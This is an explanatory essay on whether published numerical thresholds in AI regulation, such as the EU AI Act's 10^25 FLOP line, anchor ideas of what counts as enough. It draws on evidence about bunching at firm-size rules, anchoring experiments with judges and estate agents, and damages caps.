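# How published numerical thresholds in AI policy anchor expectations about what counts as enough

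## What policy thresholds are and how a published number can change behaviour

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI models partly by how much computation was used to train them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model has extra duties, including notifying the Commission and taking steps to make the model safe and secure.

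A developer whose model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP normally has none of these extra duties, but the exemption is not a finding that the model is safe. Lawmakers needed a way to decide where to look first, and developers could count training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends using such a line as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and warns against treating it as an end in itself. Still, people can easily repeat a number in a law and plan around it while forgetting the reasons behind it. Developers, regulators and the public may then come to treat a line meant to start scrutiny as a sign that everything below it is safe enough.

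### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value and treats cases above and below it differently. This definition follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, though in that version entities above the value face more regulatory scrutiny. The report's examples come from outside AI. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

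Most published AI thresholds are one of three kinds. A compute line is an amount of training compute, like the 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. For instance, a policy might require tighter security once a model can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. A pass mark is a test score that a developer or regulator uses as a cutoff for drawing a conclusion about safety.

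Capability thresholds are usually paired with pass marks. The threshold is normally described in words, and the pass mark contains the number. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer runs tests and compares the results with the pass mark. The score is therefore a proxy for the ability, and the ability is a proxy for the harm that people fear. Compute is a cruder proxy for the same thing. Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set sharp boundaries, and that any threshold favours what people can measure over what they care about.

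Lawmakers began with compute largely because developers can estimate it before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public appear only after release. A law that imposes duties during training therefore needs a quantity that developers know early. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against using compute alone. They think it works best as an initial filter that is easy to apply, since it is a limited predictor of risk and does not measure how widely people use a model.

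### How to work out training compute

For the language models now in use, a common approximation is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which accounts for two of the six operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many operations, which accounts for the other four. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

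The approximation agrees with a worked example in the Commission's guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the example, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, whose compute the Commission puts at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Six times 3.8 billion times 3.3 trillion gives the same figure. This is just below a lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model counts as "general-purpose".

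Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The calculation is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 80 percent above the European line for systemic risk, but only 18 percent of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting line in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

Suppose the developer shrinks the model to 110 billion parameters and keeps the same training text. The total drops to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, one percent under the European threshold. Nobody has a theory of why that last one percent would make the model dangerous. The result also depends on what the developer counts. Many estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Under the AI Act, the total also includes fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, and the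 production of synthetic data. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is over the threshold.

Two further facts weaken the link between a fixed compute threshold and danger. First, the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months. Second, *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model does when people use it. Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model,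 and spending unusually large amounts of compute at inference. Readers therefore cannot conclude from "below 10^25" that a model is not dangerous.

### Five ways in which a number can work

People may make that inference anyway, or they may change what they do for other reasons. At least five mechanisms could be involved. They are easy to confuse because each can leave a cluster of cases near the published figure, but they have different consequences for policy. If developers stay under a line to avoid paperwork, a lawmaker can fix the problem by changing the paperwork, but that will do little if the figure has altered what people believe about danger.

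The simplest mechanism is a **notch**, a point at which crossing a line brings a sudden jump in cost or duty. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes notches from kinks, where only the slope changes, as when a higher tax rate applies to each further euro of income. Someone who would have ended up slightly above a notch does better by stopping slightly below it, so the incentive alone can explain the behaviour, without any psychological effect. This should produce bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the line and a shortage just on the other. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, a study of taxes in Pakistan, points out that there is often a range above the line where anyone would be better off moving down. In practice some people stay there out of habit, ignorance or the trouble of adjusting. A notch should affect only those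 whom the rule binds. A university group that could never afford 10^25 FLOP has no reason to respond, nor does a developer whose models are a hundred times too large to fit under the line.

**Anchoring** is the tendency of a person's estimate or choice to move towards a number they have already seen, even when the number carries little relevant information. Psychologists know it mainly from laboratory experiments. In AI policy, it might occur when officials in a country with no compute rule meet to decide how large a model must be before it needs outside testing. If somebody mentions 10^25 at the start, the officials' answers would end up closer to 10^25 than they otherwise would have. Anchoring should raise the answers of officials who would have said 10^24 and lower those of officials who would have said 10^27. It should also affect people with nothing at stake. This separates it most clearly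 from a notch, because the cost of compliance can't explain why a person outside the rule would move towards the threshold, let alone upwards.

Sometimes people adopt a number because they expect others to adopt it. The economist Thomas Schelling described such **focal points** in bargaining and coordination, where several answers would work and the parties mostly need to choose the same one. A legislature might write 10^26 into a bill with no view about whether it is the right number, because companies already keep records against that figure and a different one would make everybody count twice. If so, institutions should copy the number exactly, since a rule at 0.8 × 10^26 would lose the benefit of a shared threshold, whereas an anchored estimate only has to be closer to the published number than it would otherwise have been. The other institutions should also follow if the first one changes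 its figure. But drafters may also copy a number exactly because borrowing text saves time, and only the drafting record can settle which explanation is right.

A published number can also act as a **signal**, meaning that people follow it because they infer that its author knows something. This is often sensible, since an outsider with no data of her own can learn from a limit set by an agency full of specialists. But if the specialists chose a round figure for convenience, she may mistake it for a measured boundary between safe and unsafe. A signal should influence people more when its author is an expert, and less once they learn that the author had no special evidence. Under pure anchoring, neither fact should make much difference. Real cases will often be mixed because official numbers nearly always come from bodies with some claim to expertise, so a fair test needs to present the same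 figure as coming from authors of different standing.

The last mechanism is that people may treat compliance as **sufficient**, so that meeting the number settles the matter. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, a study of targets in English public health care, trace this error to synecdoche, the taking of a part for the whole. A hospital that meets its waiting-time target has shown only that it meets that target, not that its care is good overall. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* adds that once the reported figures meet the target, neither government nor the public can tell whether all is well or whether the organisation has neglected whatever nobody measured. If people treat compliance as sufficient, they should stop working once they meet the threshold. For example, a developer that had planned five rounds of testing might get a passing result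 after two and cancel the other three. To show this, an observer needs evidence about the work as well as the score, because the score will look the same whether the developer stopped early or carried on.

Treating compliance as sufficient is easily mistaken for a notch, because both produce cases that only just comply. But they affect a developer that is safely below the threshold for other reasons differently. If only the notch is at work, the developer continues whatever safety work it already thought worthwhile, whereas it cuts that work back if people take compliance to mean that enough has been done.

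Health care also offers a comparison that helps separate the effect of a number from the effect of the consequences attached to it. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, examined a target shared by the countries of the United Kingdom, which was for ambulances to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Only England built the target into a public system of star ratings, and only England met it. All the services knew the figure, so knowing it cannot explain the difference. However, the countries had different health administrations, and the comparison doesn't show how much of England's success came from faster ambulances and how much from better-looking records. It does suggest that a published number may have quite a weak effect when no consequences are attached to it, and any claim about anchoring in policy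 has to take that into account.

### Measuring a pile-up at the line

Of the five predictions, bunching is the easiest to put a figure on. A simple measure is:

b = (cases observed just below the line − cases expected there without it) ÷ cases expected there without it

A value of zero means no bunching, and a value of 0.5 means 50% more cases than expected. Researchers can count the observed cases, but they have to estimate the expected number because nobody can observe the world without the rule. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* explains that they usually fit a smooth curve to the cases further from the threshold and extend it across the region near the threshold. This method assumes that the distribution would have been smooth there without the rule, and that people move in only one direction and not very far.

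The best-known example comes from French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a heavier procedure for collective dismissals, among other duties. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, report the number of firms at each size, pooled over 1994 to 2000. There are 9,916 firms with 49 employees but only 4,140 with 50, even though people who report figures loosely tend to favour round numbers, which might have produced a peak at 50.

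These counts allow a rough calculation of b. The sizes 47, 48 and 49 together contain 26,673 firms. One crude approach is to expect each of these sizes to hold as many firms as the average size between 41 and 46, which is about 7,850. The expected total is then 23,550, the excess about 3,100, and b 0.13. But small firms are more common than large ones, so the expected number should fall as size rises. If it falls at the rate that a later study estimated for French manufacturing, the expected total is about 19,700, the excess about 7,000, and b about 0.36, nearly three times as high from the same data. Anyone who reports bunching at an AI threshold will have to defend a similar choice about how to estimate the expected number, and with far fewer cases, because France has many thousands of firms near 50 employees and there are only a few models near 10^25 FLOP.

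In the later study, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records for 1995 to 2007 to infer the cost of the rules from the distribution of firm sizes. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and without the rules the number of firms declines steadily with size. The rules raise the cost of labour from the fiftieth employee on, which has two effects. Managers who would have run a firm slightly larger than 49 stop there, creating the bulge. Managers of much larger firms hire somewhat fewer people than they would have, which lowers the whole distribution above the threshold. From the size of that drop, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules add 2.3 percent to labour costs. They also estimate that a firm's total cost from the rules jumps from zero to about a fifth of one average yearly wage when it hires its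 fiftieth worker, then rises with each further hire.

Several details favour a notch over the other mechanisms. The United States, which had no comparable set of duties at 50 employees, shows no such bulge in the same study. Growth also stalls just below the threshold: 12 percent of French firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, against 4 percent of those with 47. The strongest evidence comes from Gourio and Roys, who looked separately at firms that had previously had more than 55 employees. These firms had already paid the one-off costs of learning the rules and setting up the committees. Firms with 47 to 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 to 52 by 2.57 to 1 overall, but by only 1.13 to 1 among firms that had been larger before. If the bulge came from how managers think about the number 50, it should have appeared among these firms too.

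Bunching can occur without a notch. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that have used bunching as evidence of reference dependence, the habit of judging a result against some chosen standard, in settings that include marathon times. Runners face no legal penalty for finishing just over four hours. A cluster below a line shows that the line matters to somebody, but explaining why takes other evidence, such as a comparison between people who are penalised for crossing it and people who are not.

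Bunching also doesn't show that the rule is a bad one. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French rules cost 3.4 percent of GDP when wages adjust only partly, and 1.3 percent when they adjust freely. These estimates did not count any public benefits, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2017) wrote in *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, a summary for the Banque de France, that their findings do not imply that the rules are excessive. The cost is also disputed. Gourio and Roys modelled most of it as a one-off payment of about a year's average salary, and found that abolishing the rules would raise output by less than 0.3 percent.

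A more basic objection is that many firms recorded at 49 employees may have had more. The tax records contain the headcount that employers declared. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt firm size from social security records, which employers file separately for each worker and cannot easily falsify. In those records the peak at 49 disappears. They also found that whether a firm had a works council or a profit-sharing scheme depended on its declared size, not its reconstructed size, even though labour law does not use the declared headcount to determine these duties. In practice, employers who declared too few people faced no real penalty.

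Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it could matter much, given the fines and prison sentences it can carry under French law. They also found a fainter break at 50 in the social security data. Askenazy and colleagues seem to have the better argument about the peak itself, because they compared the two measures directly and then checked which one tracked compliance. Their result would also help explain why firms just under the line looked unusually productive in earlier studies, since dividing a firm's output by too few workers overstates output per worker. Employers were still responding to the cost of crossing the line, but many did so by reporting fewer workers without changing the firm itself.

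The same doubt applies to compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking the training compute that developers report. If reported totals began to cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, developers might be training smaller models, or they might be leaving fine-tuning and synthetic data out of the count. Outsiders can check whether a reported figure is plausible by multiplying the model's parameter count by its number of training tokens and then by six, but only if the developer publishes both numbers.

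## What anchoring experiments show, and where the effect fails

Psychologists can test directly whether a number changes people's idea of how much is enough, which bunching at a threshold can't show. They randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different number, ask everyone the same question and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a consistent gap between the groups must come from the number.

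### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

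The anchoring index expresses such a gap as a share of the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the method in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They also asked a separate group the same questions without an anchor, and set their low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. Comparing the anchored estimates with that group's answers shows whether the low anchor pulled estimates down, the high anchor pulled them up, or both, which the index alone doesn't show.

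People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from the result, which was larger for those who started with 8 × 7.

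Anchors affect estimates more when they are plausible. Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*, describes an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack on the average temperature in the Antarctic. With plausible anchors of −43°C and −17°C, the average estimates were −41.1°C and −24.8°C, a gap about 0.63 times as large as the gap between the anchors. With absurd anchors of 700°C and 900°C, both groups gave estimates close to −24°C. An absurdly high anchor still seems to move estimates towards the top of the range people consider possible, but raising it further has no additional effect.

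### Why estimates move

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too soon. Suppose someone considers anything from 25 to 45 percent plausible for African countries' share of United Nations membership. She would stop at 25 if she moved up from an anchor of 10, and at 45 if she moved down from an anchor of 65. This does not easily explain why anchoring also occurs when the anchor is already inside the plausible range, where she would have no reason to adjust.

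This account also implies that people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants. They found no evidence in any of the four that time pressure strengthened anchoring. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that each river was longer or shorter than a given length. High anchors raised the average estimate by about 1,570 kilometres compared with low ones, but rushed participants were not detectably more affected. The rushed group took about half as long yet reported hardly any more time pressure, so this study was a weaker test than intended. Röseler and colleagues reject the current version of the adjustment model, though they still think that some model of this type has the best prospects.

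According to a rival account, the comparison question prompts people to search their memory for evidence that the anchor might be right. Someone considering 65 percent thinks of how many African countries there are, while someone considering 10 percent thinks of all the countries elsewhere. Those thoughts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. Röseler and colleagues think later experiments refuted this account too.

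A simpler possibility is that people take the number as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a used car is worth more than $9,000 probably has a reason for choosing that figure. This is the signal mechanism in a laboratory setting, and experimenters used the wheel to rule it out. In *Blind or Biased?*, the psychologist Englich (2006) accepts that such inferences matter in practice but argues that anchoring can occur without them. In an experiment she ran with Mussweiler, experienced trial judges moved their sentences towards one demanded by a first-year computer science student.

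Another theory, scale distortion, holds that an anchor changes how people use the numbers on a scale but not their beliefs about the thing being measured. If so, an official who has just seen 10^26 might propose a higher compute threshold without thinking that large models are any safer. The anchor would still change the law, but more evidence about the danger of large models would not correct the official's mistake, which is about the scale.

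### Estate agents and lawyers

Most people know little about United Nations membership and have no reason to care. Regulators and developers are experts in their own fields, so experiments on professionals are a better guide to what they might do.

Northcraft and Neale (1987) took dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, to see houses for sale. Every agent received the same ten-page packet of information, except that the listing price varied from 11 or 12 percent below the appraised value to 11 or 12 percent above it. Bennett reproduces the agents' average estimates:

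| Listing price shown | Estimated appraised value | Recommended selling price | Lowest offer they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 | $123,818 |

Between the lowest and highest listing prices, a difference of $30,000, the agents' average estimate of the appraised value rose by $14,550. That gives an anchoring index of 0.49, calculated from averages instead of medians. But most of the increase came between listing prices of $119,900 and $129,900. Over the remaining $20,000, the estimate rose by less than $2,000, an index of about 0.10. The agents may have resisted prices that looked too high while accepting one that was too low, or the pattern may be partly chance. The usual summary, that experts anchor about as much as anyone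 else, leaves out this difference.

A listing price also carries information, since a seller normally has some reason for it, so an agent who gives it some weight is not obviously making a mistake. The more worrying result is that only about one agent in ten named the listing price among the three main considerations behind their estimates. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* later reported an even larger anchoring index, 0.67, among professional agents.

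*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three experiments, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. In the first, German judges and prosecutors read about a rape case and imagined that a journalist had phoned to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given figure, which was one year for some and three years for others. Those asked about one year chose an average sentence of 25.4 months, and those asked about three years chose 33.4 months. The average sentences differed by 8 months and the anchors by 24, so the anchoring index is 0.33.

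In the second experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience chose a sentence in a shoplifting case. They saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told that the figure was random. Those who saw the higher demand still gave longer sentences. In the third experiment, the participants produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded so that the total was always three or nine. According to *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, the average sentence was five months after a three and eight months after a nine, an anchoring index of 0.5.

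In Englich's own account, junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal cases in court threw the dice, though Carlton Fields, like many who retell this story, says that experienced judges did. Of the junior lawyers, 79 percent said that the number on the dice was irrelevant to their decision. Experienced judges did take part in the second experiment, but they had only the researchers' word that the number was random, and some of them may have doubted it.

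The samples were also small. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) converted the results to a common measure, d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For the 39 practising judges and prosecutors, d was 0.71, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero. The evidence for anchoring among lawyers is stronger when all the experiments are combined. Across 29 studies with 8,549 participants, they found a d of 0.91 between groups with high and low anchors and 0.58 between groups with an anchor and groups without one. Researchers tend to leave disappointing results unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the figures to 0.62 and 0.40.

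Anchors influenced legal professionals slightly less than lay people in these studies, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In Englich's experiments, experience mainly made judges more confident in their sentences, which were just as biased. Her research also found that defence lawyers, whose job is to argue against the prosecutor, made recommendations closer to the prosecutor's demand when that demand was high. An organisation campaigning for a stricter AI policy threshold could make the same error by asking for a modest improvement on the official number when its own evidence supports a much larger one.

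Knowledge does seem to weaken anchoring in negotiations. Bennett cites a meta-analysis by Orr and Guthrie in which opening offers had less influence on experienced negotiators and on people with plenty of other information about the right price, though the influence was still substantial.

### Arbitrary prices that stay in order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found a reason to doubt that people later correct a biased estimate, which would make a single one matter more. They asked participants to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then state the most they would pay. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports that, for a bottle of wine, people whose digits fell between 80 and 99 offered $37.55 on average, more than three times as much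 as people with the lowest digits.

Yet the same people offered more for a better wine than for an ordinary one, whatever their digits. Ariely and his co-authors called this "coherent arbitrariness", because the first number sets the general level and people then choose consistently around it. In a related experiment, participants said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a higher payment asked for more throughout, and both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

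If regulators behave this way, a set of thresholds could look carefully designed even though its overall level was accidental. A government that had accepted 10^25 FLOP for one duty might choose 10^24 for a lighter duty and 10^26 for a heavier one. Both choices would be reasonable relative to 10^25, but nobody would have examined 10^25 itself.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. Across those studies, the effect was moderate and smaller than the early experiments had suggested. Anchors probably do influence prices, but two random digits don't typically produce a threefold difference.

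### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

Large replications have reproduced the basic effect. The Many Labs project (2014), in which dozens of research teams repeated well-known psychology experiments, included questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. One was about the height of Mount Everest, with anchors of 2,000 and 45,500 feet. The two groups' typical answers were about 8,000 and 42,550 feet in the original study, and about 11,800 and 34,500 in the replication, so the anchoring index fell from 0.79 to 0.52. For the distance from San Francisco to New York, the index fell from 0.31 to 0.25.

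Many Labs nevertheless became known for finding a larger anchoring effect than the original study. The two studies had different designs and calculated standardised effect sizes differently, so the standardised effect was larger in Many Labs even though the gap in feet and miles was smaller. The gap in real units is more useful for policy, because laws state thresholds as amounts of compute.

The evidence is much weaker for anchoring by numbers that are merely present in the surroundings. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that people's estimates moved towards numbers they had no reason to consider, such as the number on an athlete's shirt. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a statistical re-examination, found that the evidence did not support this, and Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 with a meta-analysis and new experiments. Röseler and colleagues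 also report a failure to replicate anchoring by numbers flashed too quickly for people to notice. Officials are therefore unlikely to anchor on 10^25 just because it appears in the documents on their desks. They probably have to compare it with the quantity they are trying to set.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the largest recent meta-analysis, covers 2,601 results, with an average effect of 0.825 on a scale comparable to Cohen's d. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 80 percent of people who see the high anchor give a higher estimate than the average person who sees the low one. The effect stays large after corrections for unpublished studies. However, about 94 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular setting.

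In the meta-analysis, effects were smaller, or absent, when the anchor was random, when it measured something other than the quantity in question, and when people had incentives to be accurate or received help avoiding the bias. The finding on incentives conflicts with the 1974 wheel experiment, where payment made no difference, but the meta-analysis deserves more weight because it draws on far more evidence. Developers and regulators have strong reasons to get a threshold right, or at least to get one that suits them, so they may anchor less than volunteers do.

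Anchoring is easy to detect in a group's average but hard to detect in one person, so existing tests can't identify which officials are most easily swayed. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues pooled more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that researchers could not reliably measure individual susceptibility.

### From random numbers to numbers in law

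A threshold in a law differs from a number spun on a wheel in nearly every respect that affects anchoring. Lawmakers choose it deliberately and usually give reasons. It is plausible, and it concerns the same quantity the next regulator has to decide. That regulator will also tend to ask whether her threshold should be higher or lower than the existing one, which is the comparison experimenters use to produce the effect. On this evidence, a published threshold should pull estimates toward it more strongly than a random number does.

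The laboratory result is a bias because the number is random. A number from a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is an error. An official who moves towards 10^25 may instead be treating the threshold as evidence, and the legal experiments do little to distinguish that from anchoring. Bystranowski and colleagues found an effect of d = 0.52 for irrelevant numbers and 0.59 for relevant ones, such as awards in similar cases, both compared with no anchor. That difference could easily be due to chance. Their irrelevant group also included meaningful numbers, such as awards in unrelated cases, so it does not show what a purely random number would do.

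Compensation claims fall between random numbers and expert estimates, since the claimant knows the case but wants more money. In an experiment by Malouff and Schutte, mock jurors read the same facts about an injury and saw a request for between $100,000 and $700,000. Average awards rose from $90,333 at the lowest request to $421,538 at the highest, or about 55 cents for each extra dollar requested (an index of 0.55). Bystranowski and colleagues cite a study by Chapman and Bornstein in which larger requests raised the award without changing how serious people thought the harm was, which suggests that jurors don't simply take a large request as a sign of a serious injury. However, Englich reports that requests in that study did affect how likely people thought it was that the defendant had caused the injury.

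In 2005, the US Supreme Court made the previously mandatory federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Bennett, a federal judge who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, points out that sentence lengths hardly changed, although many judges had long disliked the guidelines. In fiscal year 2011, 1.9 percent of defendants received a sentence above the guideline range, and 18.6 percent received one below it that the government had not requested. Bennett attributes this stability to anchoring, because judges learn the calculated range early in the process.

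His explanation is possible, but the figures don't establish it. Judges still had to calculate the range, and a sentence inside it may have been the easiest to defend on appeal. Some judges presumably agreed with the guidelines, or wanted to treat defendants as other courts did. Every judge saw the range before passing sentence, so there is no comparison group. Bennett's proposed remedy, having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the guideline range, would help to create one. Regulators could do the same with a compute threshold by recording their staff's own estimates before anyone mentions 10^25.

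No published experiment or survey appears to have tested anchoring on AI thresholds directly, though such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign policy officials to see 10^25 FLOP, 10^26 FLOP or no number, then ask them how much training compute should trigger outside testing. To separate anchoring from signalling, they could tell some officials that the number came from a panel of experts and others that a computer had picked it at random.

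The researchers would have to decide beforehand whether to calculate the index from the exponents, 25 and 26, or from the raw totals. Suppose the index was 0.36, as it was for the wheel. If they used exponents, the typical exponents in the two groups would differ by 0.36, which makes one group's threshold about 2.3 times the other's. If they used raw totals, the typical answers would differ by about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the European threshold. Exponents are probably the better choice, because officials who disagree about compute tend to disagree by factors of ten.

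## Damages caps, interest ceilings, minimum wages and minimum card payments

Legal ceilings and floors change some people's behaviour simply because those people obey the law. But a limit may also influence people whose choices it doesn't restrict, such as a juror who wanted to award far less than the cap or a borrower who could pay far more than the minimum. Researchers have found signs of this in lawsuits, credit card pricing, wage bargaining and card repayments, though the reason is probably not the same in every case.

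### Caps on damages

American juries can order a defendant to pay compensatory damages, which make up for the victim's losses, and sometimes punitive damages, which are meant as punishment. At least 30 states have passed caps on damages since 1970, according to *Damage Caps and Settlement* (Babcock and Pogarsky, 1999). Legislators intended the caps to reduce awards.

Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999), in *Anchoring in the Courtroom*, tested whether a cap might instead push awards up. Students read about a personal injury case and awarded compensatory and punitive damages. Some were told that punitive damages were capped at $100,000, $5 million or $50 million. These figures were the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the awards in a pilot test, according to Greene, Coon and Bornstein (2001) in *The Effects of Limiting Punitive Damage Awards*. As the cap rose, punitive awards became larger and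 more varied, and so did compensatory awards, which had no cap. A second experiment replicated the effect.

The rise in punitive awards is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because a higher cap limits fewer awards and so can raise the average on its own. Imagine five jurors who, without a cap, would award $100,000, $1 million, $5 million, $20 million and $60 million. The middle column below shows their average award if a cap only lowers the awards above it. The last column shows the average if the jurors below the cap also raise their awards a tenth of the way towards it.

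| Cap | Average if the cap only blocks higher awards | Average if lower awards also move towards the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $17.2 million | $17.2 million |
| $5 million | $3.2 million | $3.4 million |
| $50 million | $15.2 million | $18.7 million |

In the middle column, the average rises with the cap even though no juror has changed their mind, but it never exceeds the average without a cap. Only a pull towards the cap can raise it above that level. Robbennolt's later review, *Determining Punitive Damages* (2002), reports that when the cap was high for the case, students awarded more than a control group that saw no cap. A dissertation at the University of North Dakota, *The Effects Of Punitive Damage Limitations And Split-Recovery Statutes*, found the same with a $5 million cap, in a case about a patient who caught HIV from a company's blood supply.

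In an earlier experiment that the review also describes, Saks and colleagues told some students about a cap on damages for pain and suffering. The cap made awards smaller and less varied when the injury was severe, but larger and more varied when it was less severe.

Greene and her co-authors tested only a low dollar cap, $200,000, on 320 students. The average punitive award fell from $1,579,000 to $107,000. A few very large awards had inflated the first average, so the typical award fell less sharply, from about $240,000 to about $76,000 on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used for their tests. Compensatory awards did not change, which seems at odds with Robbennolt and Studebaker's result, although a study with no high cap had little chance of finding an upward pull. Another group could not award punitive damages at all, and these students raised their compensatory awards until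 the total roughly matched what jurors without any limit awarded. They seem to have had an overall sum in mind and to have used compensatory damages to reach it.

A student who has never seen a damages award might reasonably take a $50 million cap as a hint about what serious cases are worth. None of these experiments rules out such signalling. Judges should need the hint less, but LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) describes an experiment in which judges who knew of a cap awarded about $100,000, twice as much as judges who did not.

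Court records are mixed. Robbennolt's review cites a comparison of 45 counties in 1996 that found no significant difference in punitive awards between states with and without caps. Other researchers found that caps reduced malpractice payments, and one pair found higher awards in Indiana, which had a cap, than in Michigan and Ohio, which did not. States that adopt caps may have had unusual awards to begin with, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number. Several states also forbid anyone to tell the jury about the cap, and a cap cannot anchor jurors who have never heard of it. The lack of a clear effect in court records is therefore only weak evidence against the experimental results.

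### One cap, two sides

Fewer than a tenth of American lawsuits reach trial, so a cap may influence the two sides' expectations more than it influences juries. Babcock and Pogarsky had students play plaintiffs and defendants negotiating an injury case. Legal fees mounted as they negotiated, and their course grades depended on the outcome. Without a cap, the average settlement was $490,000. With a cap of $250,000, pairs were slightly more likely to settle, and they settled for less.

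The same researchers then tested a cap far above the value of the claim. In Pogarsky and Babcock (2001), *Damage Caps, Motivated Anchoring, and Bargaining Impasse*, 462 students negotiated, some of them under a cap of $1 million. The cap ruled out almost no settlement the parties were likely to reach, so it should have been legally irrelevant, but fewer pairs settled when it applied.

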